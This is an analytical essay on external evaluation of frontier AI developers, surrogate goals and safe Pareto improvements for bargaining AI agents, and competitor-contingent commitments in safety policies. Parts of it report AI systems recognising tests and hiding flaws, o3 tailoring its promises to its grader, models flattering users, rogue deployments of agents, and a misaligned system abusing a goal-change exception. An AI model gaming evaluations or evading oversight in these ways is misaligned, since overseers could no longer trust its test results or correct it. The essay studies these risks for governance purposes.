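The public and governments also learn from published results. For example, people planning regulation need to know how quickly AI is speeding up its own development, and the companies have the best data on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's assessment led many people to expect faster progress. Since developers use similar methods, a finding about one is also some evidence about the others.

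Anthropic contributed staff time and free use of its models to help produce this information, and anyone could read the conclusions. Published results are therefore a public good as defined in the first section, and a company that considers only its own interest will probably supply too few of them.

Test methods can spread in the same way. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks the companies' employees for their substantial work on a process that had no established template. Later participants can start from the template they helped create. The method is reusable because it examines a company's agents in general and doesn't depend on any particular release.

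METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could have started small ones in February and March but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down, though it expected this to change within months. A government can use that finding even if the companies don't act on it.

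However, a developer can also misuse a published test by training its models on the questions. The procedure remains useful, but evaluators have to keep writing new questions, again at their own expense.

### Tests that need a partner

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards on their models so that the tests could run.

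Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including requests about biological weapons. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke false statements. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of these questions and made more mistakes.

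Anthropic had a commercial interest in criticizing a competitor's models, so its praise for o3 is fairly credible and its criticism of GPT-4o needs more caution. A developer could have run many of these tests alone by paying for access to its competitor's models, but the competitor had to agree to relax safeguards that would have interfered with some of the tests.

The 2026 pilot avoided some of the difficulty by having the four companies give their most capable internal models, along with the models' written reasoning, to METR rather than to competitors. METR could therefore study unreleased models, whereas the 2025 exchange covered only models already on the market.

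### Models that recognise a test

Tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, with 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one test and one real case, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and humans scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

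A model can recognise a test without cheating on it, but Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 showed how the two could combine, since the late version of the model kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed its grader would reward. In the earlier example, suppose that a flawed model recognises the tests half the time and hides its flaw whenever it does. Testing then finds 40% of flaws instead of 80%, and even a company that acts on every bad result has a 6% chance of releasing a flawed model. The company may also be more confident than it would have been without testing, and release the model sooner.

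Embedded evaluators could help here because they can study models during training and observe agents in the company's everyday work. Real work contains no test for a model to detect, although the model might wrongly suspect one. But this evidence has gaps too, since dangerous situations are rare in ordinary work and an agent that behaves badly may hide it.

Another difficulty is that AI increasingly analyses the evidence. Anthropic warns in its policy that once models can automate research, they may do much of the work behind risk assessments and be capable of manipulating it. METR used most of the free tokens it got from Anthropic for data analysis, so Claude presumably helped METR examine the company that developed it. Independent evaluators are therefore no longer enough, and somebody also has to check the tools they use.

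### Who decides what outsiders learn

A company that admits evaluators still controls much of what the public sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable safety concern, but the redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interest, and readers can't tell which mattered more. METR could at least list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

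The terms have improved since the spring. In the pilot, a company could withdraw without the public finding out at any time before it approved the use of its private information. METR also let companies remove some details without saying so in the report. It admits that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions.

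Even in October 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR had agreed to these terms before the new arrangement, and Anthropic made no redactions. But the review relied entirely on the Risk Report, so it could assess Anthropic's reasoning much better than its factual claims.

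Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and they are too close to those they assess. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that comparing METR to bank supervisors is misleading, because Anthropic can revoke all of METR's authority.

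The objection about authority seems right, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic could end METR's access and face only bad publicity. The objection about independence is weaker, because METR has publicly criticised Anthropic several times. In May 2026 METR found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR is also funded by donations and took no payment for its work on the acceleration. By August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably keep operating if it lost one company's goodwill, though not if it lost every company's.

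Accenture has a clearer conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic itself says the money should come from a common pool or from governments, but neither source exists yet. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, which reduces the conflict, but relying on its approval alone would still be risky.

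Embedding also creates a security risk, because every evaluator with an employee's access is another target for thieves or spies. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it now holds secrets from several frontier developers.

### Results that don't compare

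Even honest test results from two companies may not show which company's model is safer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. An agent's abilities also depend on the software around the model, and better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Repeating another group's test may require the model's weights, which closed developers keep private.

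OpenAI and Anthropic warned in 2025 that their exchange wasn't a precise comparison, since each knew its own models much better than the other's. METR was better placed to compare companies in its pilot, because it used one process for all four, but it tried "not to invite salient comparisons" on capability or safety. This probably made it easier for the companies to take part, but it also prevented customers, employees and governments from using the results to reward the safest company.

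One developer can't solve this by testing more. It could publish its methods in full and let others repeat them, but a comparison needs results from at least two companies under the same conditions.

### Does candour cost more than silence?

A developer that reports its own problems may look worse than one that says nothing. When METR published its assessment in November, Scripps News ran the headline *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had described its access to Anthropic's data as unprecedented, so there was no equally detailed figure for any competitor. Readers could easily conclude that Anthropic was unusually reckless, when it had only been measured more closely than other developers. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed, though he also praised the company for allowing the investigation.

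OpenAI has fared worse, since California's lawsuit cites the company's own incident reports. But it's hard to tell how much of the harm to OpenAI came from reporting incidents and how much came from causing them. OpenAI also drew criticism for its slow notification in the Medicare case, so staying silent can hurt a developer too once the facts come out.

Being open about risks has some commercial benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he doesn't single out outside evaluation. Nobody has measured how this openness affects a developer's sales, hiring or legal costs. My guess is that the penalty is small for a company whose results are merely worrying, and much larger for one that has to admit harm.

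If so, the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to keep evaluators out, and voluntary disclosure will make the industry look safer than it is. A law requiring all frontier developers to admit evaluators would remove the advantage of keeping them out. Amodei proposed one in November, and Anthropic aims to publish a plan by 15 December for how governments could fund embedded evaluators and protect their access and independence.

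## Designing AI systems that avoid destructive bargaining

Companies and governments may increasingly let AI systems negotiate for them, and two systems that each work as intended can still do serious damage if they fail to agree. For example, one may threaten to harm the other's owner and carry out the threat when the other refuses to pay, which leaves both owners worse off. A developer can try to design its own system to make such failures rarer or less harmful. The evidence for these designs is mostly mathematical, with a few experiments on language models.

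### How bargaining fails

If both sides could predict how a conflict would end, they could agree on that result and avoid the damage. Private information makes this difficult. A threatener doesn't know how much harm the target would endure before giving in, and the target doesn't know whether the threatener is bluffing. A higher demand brings the threatener more if the target accepts, but the target is more likely to refuse it. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) attributes costly conflict to this trade-off between risk and reward.

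Firm commitments can make bargaining worse. An AI system might bind itself more tightly than a person can, for instance by handing a negotiation to a successor with fixed instructions that others can audit. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either notices the conflict. A system could promise to back down if the demands conflict, but the other side could then exploit the promise by demanding more.

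Spite is a third cause. Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own satisfaction. Such an agent minds a destructive conflict less because the other side suffers too, and it gets more out of winning.

### A decoy for threats

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) proposes giving an agent a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal for others to threaten in place of what really matters. In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. Alice then makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, so Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay and Bob carries out this threat, he makes a harmless sphere and she stays alive.

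In Baumann's notation, Alice replaces her utility function U with U + V, where V represents her new aversion to the sphere. People can't easily change what they care about, but a developer may be able to choose an AI system's goals. Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Baumann named it, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

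Suppose that a threatener demands 4 units from a target, which pays 70% of the time. When the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, at a cost of 10 to the target and 1 to itself. On average they get:

- Target: 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × (−10) = −5.8
- Threatener: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−1) = 2.5

Now suppose the target is an AI system with a surrogate goal. It still pays 70% of the time, and the threat still costs the threatener 1 to carry out, but it no longer harms the system's owner:

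- Target's owner: 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 0 = −2.8
- Threatener: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−1) = 2.5

The owner is 3 units better off and the threatener loses nothing. The 70% affects only the size of the gain. If the target pays with probability p, its owner's expected payoff is −4p − 10(1 − p) without the surrogate and −4p with it. The difference is 10(1 − p), which is positive unless the target always pays, in which case it is zero.

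The owner therefore doesn't need to know p, which is an advantage over negotiating a settlement. Suppose the owner offers 3 units in return for being left alone. If both sides believe the target pays 70% of the time, the offer suits them both. But a threatener that believes the target pays 95% of the time expects 3.75 units from its threat and will turn the offer down.

A surrogate goal removes the harm from threats that the threatener carries out, but it doesn't stop extortion, since the owner still loses 4 whenever the system gives in. The harm from carried-out threats may be by far the larger part of the problem if it is a ruined company or a war.

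### What the threatener has to know and believe

A surrogate goal can work without the threatener adopting one or signing an agreement, but the threatener must know about it. A threatener that doesn't know will threaten the original goal, and the owner will still expect −5.8, the same as without a surrogate.

Baumann points out that once Alice cares about the sphere, she has a strong reason to keep this secret, because anyone who finds out can use it to threaten her. It's easier to announce the surrogate goal before adopting it, which a developer can do while still building the system.

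The threatener also has to believe the announcement. If the surrogate goal is fake, the system won't give in to threats against it, and a threatener that carries out its threat loses 1. A threatener that is 90% sure the goal is real therefore expects 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.15 from threatening the surrogate, less than the 2.5 it can get from the original threat. When the two threats are otherwise equally attractive, even a small doubt leads the threatener to choose the original one, which the surrogate goal was meant to prevent.

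The target can compensate the threatener for this doubt. If it gives in to 80% of threats against the surrogate, a threatener that is more than 87.5% sure will prefer to threaten the surrogate, and the owner's expected payoff is −3.2. DiGiovanni suggests that the owner can take a smaller loss if the target responds equally to a surrogate threat that lowers the threatener's payoff slightly less when carried out. If carrying out the threat lowers that payoff by 0.5 instead of 1, the threatener expects 2.65 from threatening a surrogate it fully believes in, and the owner loses nothing extra on each threat.

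Baumann hopes that advanced AI systems will be able to verify each other's goals, perhaps by running faithful simulations. This isn't easy with current models, because a rival can't determine a language model's goals from its weights, and behavioural tests aren't conclusive when the model can recognise them. Letting a rival examine the weights would also defeat the purpose of guarding them. An embedded evaluator that both sides trust could perhaps vouch for the surrogate goal instead, but the evaluator would also have to rely on imperfect tests.

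Finally, the threatener must be at least as willing to threaten the surrogate as the original goal. Baumann's ideal surrogate is "threatener-neutral", meaning it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. Death threats are illegal and threats to make platinum spheres presumably aren't, so Alice might receive more threats. In the numerical example, the owner's gain disappears if threats become about 2.1 times as common (5.8 ÷ 2.8). But if platinum becomes scarce, Bob may go back to threatening her life.

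The best surrogate goal is therefore about as hard to threaten as the original goal, even as circumstances change. But the target usually doesn't know how hard each threat would be for the threatener. Baumann names this private information as a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* and develops a mathematical model of it in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019).

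Suppose that one kind of threatener loses 0.5 by carrying out the surrogate threat and another kind loses 2, while both lose 1 by carrying out the original threat. If the target pays 70% of the time, the second kind expects only 2.2 from the surrogate and sticks to the original threat. To get the second kind to switch, the target has to pay slightly more than 75% of the time. Because the target can't tell the two kinds apart, it has to pay the first kind just as often. The first kind then expects nearly 2.9 per threat, so it has a reason to make more threats.

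Bob could also threaten Alice's life and the sphere together. Baumann suggests making the surrogate open-ended, with Alice minding larger spheres more, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger one. Several agents may also care about the same thing. If each member of a family picks a different surrogate, Bob may still prefer a death threat because it pressures them all at once. They would have to coordinate their surrogates to prevent this, so a design that one agent can adopt alone may need some coordination once many adopt it.

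### The temptation to stop paying

Once a harmless surrogate is in place, the system's owner would like the system to refuse threats more often, since refusing no longer leads to harm. If the system never paid and the threatener kept threatening the surrogate, the owner would lose nothing. But the threatener can go back to threatening the original goal. The table assumes the system still pays 70% of the time in that case, and that the threatener knows this.

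| How often the system pays for the surrogate | Threatener expects from the surrogate | Threatener's choice | Owner expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | Original goal | −5.8 |
| 70% | 2.5 | Either | −2.8 or −5.8 |
| 80% | 3.0 | Surrogate | −3.2 |
| 100% | 4.0 | Surrogate | −4.0 |

Conceding too rarely is worse than conceding too often, because it eliminates the benefit rather than just reducing it. The owner should therefore aim above the original rate, but only slightly, because generous concessions attract threats from people who wouldn't otherwise make them.

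The owner could also break the tie at 70% by making the system give in less often to threats against the original goal, for example 65% of the time. The owner loses nothing by this if every threatener switches to the surrogate. But against a threatener that overlooks the surrogate, the owner's expected value falls from −5.8 to −6.1.

The temptation also affects decisions that the owner makes elsewhere. An owner who knows that conflict will be harmless may choose a more aggressive system to begin with, much as an insured driver may take less care. DiGiovanni distinguishes two standards that a threatener might apply:

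- Participation independence: the system demands the same as it would if the other side had declined to take part in the design.
- Foreknowledge independence: the system demands the same as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would decline.

A system that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part meets the first standard, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known the other side would decline. It's still unclear which standard a threatener would insist on. The second is much harder to verify, because it covers everything the owner decided while expecting the surrogate to work.

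Competition makes the problem worse. If aggressive systems win more, an owner who resists the temptation may lose ground to one who doesn't. One remedy is to adopt the surrogate goal first, then let the system decide how tough to be. Because the system itself cares about the surrogate, it has a reason not to provoke threats against the surrogate. This is why DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may only work if a developer adopts them before making other commitments about bargaining.

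A simpler policy is never to give in to threats. If everyone believes the owner will follow it, nobody has a reason to make a threat, and the owner loses nothing. But some threateners may already have committed to carrying out their threats, or may want to punish the owner for adopting the policy. In the example, refusing every threat is worse for the owner than a working surrogate if threateners still carry out more than 28% of the original threats. Baumann suggests introducing the surrogate first and considering tougher policies later, so that any punishment falls on the surrogate.

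Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently thought of a similar idea, raises a different objection. He argues that a system with a surrogate goal has a reason to change its goals again, because it now truly cares about the sphere and would like a decoy for that too. Baumann replies that the system could also value keeping its goals as they are, but acknowledges that it's unclear how to implement this without also blocking useful changes.

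### The general theory

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, generalise the idea. In their setting, each owner hands a decision to a representative, such as an AI system or a lawyer. The owners can't predict what the representatives will do, but they can restrict the representatives' options and change the payoffs the representatives try to maximise. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves no owner worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone:

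u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty

Here Γ is the original game, Γˢ is the changed one, Π gives the outcome when the representatives play a game, and u lists what that outcome is worth to each owner. The inequality must hold for each owner separately.

Their main example is about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or hold back, with or without an army. If both send armies to demand it, they fight a devastating war. To avoid this, both countries can tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same strategic problem as before and should handle it the same way, but a clash now does no harm. Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's, because otherwise one could send its army and take the desert.

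This argument depends on two assumptions. The representatives must ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they must play two games in the same way if the games differ only in labels and in the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a representative may take more risks when a clash means an argument between diplomats than when it means war.

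Some safe Pareto improvements need a commitment from only one side. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots choose between two projects and share a resource. The first robot has an incentive to steal the resource, so the second guards it closely, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the second has no reason to guard the resource.

However, this could change which project the robots settle on, to the second owner's disadvantage. The first owner therefore also changes what its robot tries to maximise, so that the contest between the projects stays the same. The second owner only has to see the first owner's commitment and respond sensibly, and needs no special ability to make commitments itself.

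A first owner who can make binding commitments might prefer to grab a larger share, but Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that others often retaliate against commitments they consider unfair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Simple theory predicts that the second player will accept almost nothing, but in experiments people often split the money equally. A safe Pareto improvement leaves no one worse off, so it gives nobody a reason to retaliate.

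### Experiments with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead, so both threats cost it the same, as the theory requires.

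The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples so that it responds to both kinds of threat in the same way.
- A three-step procedure. The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the corresponding real threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version. Each step happens in a separate conversation.
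- The same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the real one. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, followed closely by the three-step procedure, and the simple prompt did much worse. They also used 1,216 scenarios without threats to check for an unwanted side effect, which was that models had started to prevent money from being burned in general.

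| Method | Approximate change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

A model that knows it faces a surrogate threat might give in less often, because it knows that refusing will cause no real harm. The three-step procedure guards against this by keeping any mention of surrogates out of the conversation that produces the decision. The software around the model may also be easier to show to a threatener than a goal inside the model's weights, though the owner would still have to prove that it really uses this software.

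These results show that the target's side of the design is feasible in simple cases. The models were old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and they could only give in or refuse. GPT-3.5 often declined to rewrite threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers also had to adjust their prompts, because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in even to pointless ones.

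More importantly, no AI system played the threatener. The experiments therefore don't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate and switch to targeting it, and the case for one developer acting alone depends on that.

### Training against spite

Spite can defeat a surrogate goal. Suppose the threatener in the earlier example gains 0.05 units from each unit of harm to the target's owner. Carrying out the original threat, which does 10 units of harm, then gives it 0.5 units. This raises the value of the original threat from 2.5 to 2.65, so the threatener prefers it to the harmless one. If the threatener gets more than 0.1 units from each unit of harm, it gains overall from doing the damage even with no hope of payment.

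Macé and colleagues describe several ways in which training could make a system spiteful. If a developer selects the agent that scores highest relative to the others, an agent gains as much from lowering the others' scores as from raising its own. A reputation for spite can make others give in, so training might reward spite. A model that learns from people may copy their desire for revenge. A model could also become spiteful by generalising badly from something reasonable, such as deterrence.

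Macé and colleagues propose changes to address these causes of spite. A developer could score agents on absolute performance, use fewer games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and remove vindictive examples from human data. It could also reward agents for benefiting others, or search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there. These changes might be inexpensive, but the researchers haven't tested them and aren't confident they would work. A developer would also need to distinguish spite from justified punishment, since an agent that never punishes bad behaviour can't deter it.

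One developer can reduce spite in its own systems without help, and everyone who deals with those systems benefits whether or not they know about the change. If others do know, they may offer a less spiteful system worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may know little about how the developer trained its system. The researchers consider training systems to be less spiteful moderately more likely to do good than harm.

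But this training only protects a developer's owners and customers from its own systems' needless conflicts. It doesn't make a rival's system less spiteful, so whether a developer's surrogate goal works depends partly on how its rivals train their systems.

### Designs that both sides have to adopt

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when each side would choose a safe Pareto improvement out of self-interest. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code. In one example, two AI assistants have to agree on one of three times for a meeting. The first is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite time, they don't meet and both owners get nothing.

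DiGiovanni and colleagues add a way to renegotiate. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result is bad for both, and the two programs accept the same better outcome, such as the third time slot, they choose that instead. Otherwise they stick to the original plans. If only one player adds this feature, that player gains nothing from it, and loses only if others treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if players are certain others won't do this, each can expect to do at least as well with some renegotiating program as without one.

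Players might still disagree about which better outcome to choose, which would bring back the original problem. To avoid this, each program can name a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program, and the final outcome is chosen from the overlap. With further assumptions, each player then gets at least the lowest payoff it would have in any efficient outcome (one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other). In the meeting example, this guarantees each owner 1, as much as if its assistant had given in. A player can safely accept this fallback because the other side gets no more than it would by giving in completely.

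These proofs assume that the programs can read each other precisely and that the players choose them independently. DiGiovanni (2026) also acknowledges that the published method needs reworking because it offers its fallback too freely, which invites exploitation. An opponent might also notice only that a system renegotiates, and bargain harder against all such systems. The theory therefore gives a developer a reason to offer renegotiation before its rivals do, but mainly if AI systems become far more transparent than they are now.

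Other designs require both sides to commit in advance. One is simulated conflict, in which they agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study "token games", in which the players commit to act on the result of a game that has no direct consequences.

One of their examples is a version of Chicken, where two players each dare or swerve. If both dare, each loses 9. The players agree on actions and payments that give each of them half the original payoff plus 2.5:

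| Result | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

No result is worse for either player, and the incentives keep the same pattern, so both should accept the agreement even if they disagree about who would have swerved. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 options. Token games with payments offered safe Pareto improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments also made it harder for players to agree on an improvement, because they could use the payments to haggle over the gains.

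All of these agreements need some form of enforcement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks at commitments that others can verify only afterwards, which is a weaker requirement than reading the other side's code in advance. Even so, a developer can't use a joint commitment until its rival also commits.

| Design | What one developer can do | What the other side has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training against spite | Change its own training | Nothing |
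| Surrogate goal | Build it into its own system | Know of it, believe it, and be as willing to threaten the surrogate |
| One-sided safe Pareto improvement | Commit its own system | See the commitment, believe it and respond sensibly |
| Renegotiation | Offer it, at little cost if others don't punish it | Use a compatible program |
| Simulated conflict or token game | Propose it | Make the same binding commitment |

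### Keeping the option open

If these designs are useful, capable AI systems may discover and adopt them without help. DiGiovanni thinks this is likely but far from certain, because early systems or their developers might rule the designs out by accident. For instance, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

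DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans, and considers the added danger minimal. That seems optimistic, since a misaligned system could abuse the exception by claiming a change it wanted was a surrogate goal. It would be safer for the developer to decide on any surrogate goal before deploying the system.

Without waiting for its competitors, a developer can at least check whether its own models give bad advice about commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes plans to test whether models endorse such commitments. The developer may well find problems, since DiGiovanni's impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background material.

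## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

A competitor-contingent commitment is a safety promise that applies only if competitors are in a stated position or take stated precautions. Anthropic added three to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. In the same revision, it withdrew a broader promise to hold back unsafe models. By contrast, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clauses that let them weaken some safeguards if a competitor's are weaker.

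### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time.

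Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always contained an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces its history. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The October 2024 version was much broader, and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer created a serious risk by passing, or being about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

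Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. It no longer includes the promise to pause. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, so the change affects only the stronger ones that future models would need.

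Four smaller revisions followed. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and still seemed to be the latest on 12 November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no entry on Anthropic's policy page newer than the August Risk Report.

Version 3.4 has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans on its own | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
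|---|---|---|
| Models significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Models replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security of about level 4 |
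| Misaligned models could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies and on how Anthropic monitors them | A strong argument that the models won't do this |
| Models automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | Security research, complete logs, alignment tests, better jailbreak testing and an externally reviewed report | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

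Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and sabotage, but it makes no such prediction for new weapons. It also says it can't guarantee the safety of models that automate research. For those models, it recommends controls that restrict even a company's chief executive.

One way to reach the research threshold is for the pace of progress to double, which Anthropic defines as two years' normal progress in one. In its example, developers normally triple their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 9. Doubling the pace would multiply it by 81 in a year. The July revision added that steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have been much slower without AI.

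Anthropic details its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but not binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached its goal of matching its bug-bounty participants at finding jailbreaks in October 2026, nearly three months early. So a company can meet a safety goal without having threatened to pause if it fails. But Anthropic picked goals it thought it could achieve, and it could reach all of them while the risk remained too high.

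### Three promises about competitors

The commitments that depend on what competitors do are in an appendix to version 3.4. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
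| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

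Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead requires it to give up part of that lead, but not all of it. If Anthropic were nine months ahead and needed six months of safety work, it could finish the work and still be first. If it needed a year, its lead would run out and the promise would lapse before the work was done.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors does not bind it if even one company has a highly capable model and poor safeguards. Evidence that every competitor is careful is also hard to get. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each of four competitors was careful, and these judgements were independent, it would be only 66% sure that all four were (0.9⁴).

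Neither promise to delay applies when several developers are close together and at least one is careless. This is probably the most dangerous situation and may well be the most likely. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to doing so. It did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

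The promise to match a better safeguard is the easiest to apply, because Anthropic only has to learn about one measure at one company. The promise would do more good if other developers made it too. For example, if OpenAI had made it and its misuse classifiers were clearly worse than Anthropic's inexpensive ones, OpenAI might have had to improve them.

### Going ahead because others are dangerous

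When no promise to delay applies, Anthropic can release a risky model on the grounds that competitors' models are risky anyway. It has to explain itself if it judges the industry-wide absolute risk from systems like its own to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Its Risk Report must then also cover:

- How its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors.
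- How these comparisons affected its assessment of the risk.
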